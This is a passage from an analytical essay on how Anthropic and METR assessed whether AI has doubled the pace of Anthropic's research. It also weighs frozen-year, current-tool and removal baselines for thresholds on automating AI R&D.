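The published evidence relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR calculated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released.

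Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the baseline. The index measures well-specified tasks, which software or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's concern that progress on messier tasks may not have accelerated as much.

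The pace of progress can double without AI causing the whole increase. If the company now makes two units of progress a year instead of one, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, AI alone has raised the pace only to 1.8 units. A threshold that required AI to double the pace by itself would still be some way off. Under Anthropic's wording, doubling the total pace is enough if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

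Anthropic had come close to this threshold earlier in the year. In its August risk report, it publicly put the acceleration below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the private version's indicators implied 1.97. That figure would have reached 2 if the baseline, the pace without AI, had been only 1.5% slower, and nobody knows the baseline nearly that precisely.

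METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by then. After the November assessment, Cotra wrote that, from her reading of METR's report and the policy, "it looks like" the threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

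On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share-sale prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, it had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's future research.

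It makes sense for a safety rule to take expected acceleration into account, because benchmark scores show acceleration only after the research that caused it. A company that waited to see two years of progress in a single year would always act late. But the decision then depends on a forecast as well as a baseline, and outsiders can't properly check either. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them, and the forecasts were among the material it removed from METR's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to weigh the evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has promised an analysis of the company's pace and where it stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating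 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

A threshold for people's productivity would have given a very different answer. In the informal polls that METR considered weak evidence, Anthropic's staff estimated their speed-up at about 12 times, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Even if those estimates are far too high, staff may be several times as productive at their own tasks while the company as a whole progresses only twice as fast, because some of its work has to wait for experiments or computing power. Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress. OpenAI's 2024 baseline for researchers and Anthropic's baseline of past progress could therefore produce dates years apart, even for the same company.

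News reports of the assessment mostly described the result as a speedup over a year earlier. By that measure, the acceleration would disappear if Anthropic merely kept up its new pace. In November 2027 it would be developing its models as fast as a year before, but twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, so it would still meet a doubling threshold tied to that fixed period.

### Frozen year, current tools or removal

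The main advantage of a frozen baseline is that its meaning does not change. Forecasts from 2024 and 2028 can refer to the same event, and a company cannot avoid a threshold by gradually improving its staff's tools. Its weakness is that the event matters less over time to anyone deciding what to do now. In the example, AI alone passes people using year-0 AI after 2.3 years, but at that point people using current AI still produce about a third more than AI alone.

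A frozen baseline also cannot distinguish between systems that have passed it, unless the developer sets further thresholds against the same year. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it set one of its tests for the "Critical" level of self-improvement at a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Further thresholds keep the baseline useful for longer, but they do not make it easier to measure. By 2030, evaluators who need a new human result with the tools of 2021 will have to find people who can still work that way.

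A baseline of people with current tools suits questions about replacement. An employer can use it to estimate what would be lost by dismissing staff, and nobody has to reconstruct old working conditions, because the baseline is the staff as they work now. But the results go out of date with each new model, and a forecaster has to predict how people's contribution will change as well as how AI will. If people always add something to what AI produces alone, AI never reaches the milestone, even when the difference is too small to notice. For example, if people contribute a constant 100 units, AI alone produces more than 99.6% as much as people with AI by year 10 but still has not passed them.

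A removal test avoids both the ageing and the endless postponement if it allows for a small loss. Cotra's threshold for automating AI research, for instance, requires progress to slow by less than 25% when the staff leave. In the worked example, a 25% limit gives a date of about year 2.3 if the human contribution falls and year 3.6 if it stays constant. Nobody has to choose a year for the tools, because the test compares the same organisation with and without its people at a single time. However, the date depends heavily on the size of the permitted loss. With a constant contribution, lowering the limit to 5% moves the date from year 3.6 to year 6.2.

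Removal tests are hard to run because no company will stop its researchers' work for one. They also don't address the danger that concerned Hong and colleagues, who asked how much an AI system helps a novice in a laboratory. Removing the novice would show only what the system could do there by itself.

Anthropic's policy includes something close to a removal test alongside its test of pace. The company also meets its threshold if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. In the example, people with AI produce twice as much as unaided people after about 2.8 years, but the AI can work without them only in year 4, so the test of pace gives the earlier warning. Anthropic's findings from November 2026 follow the same order, since the company expects its progress to double but does not think Mythos 5.2 is close to replacing its researchers.
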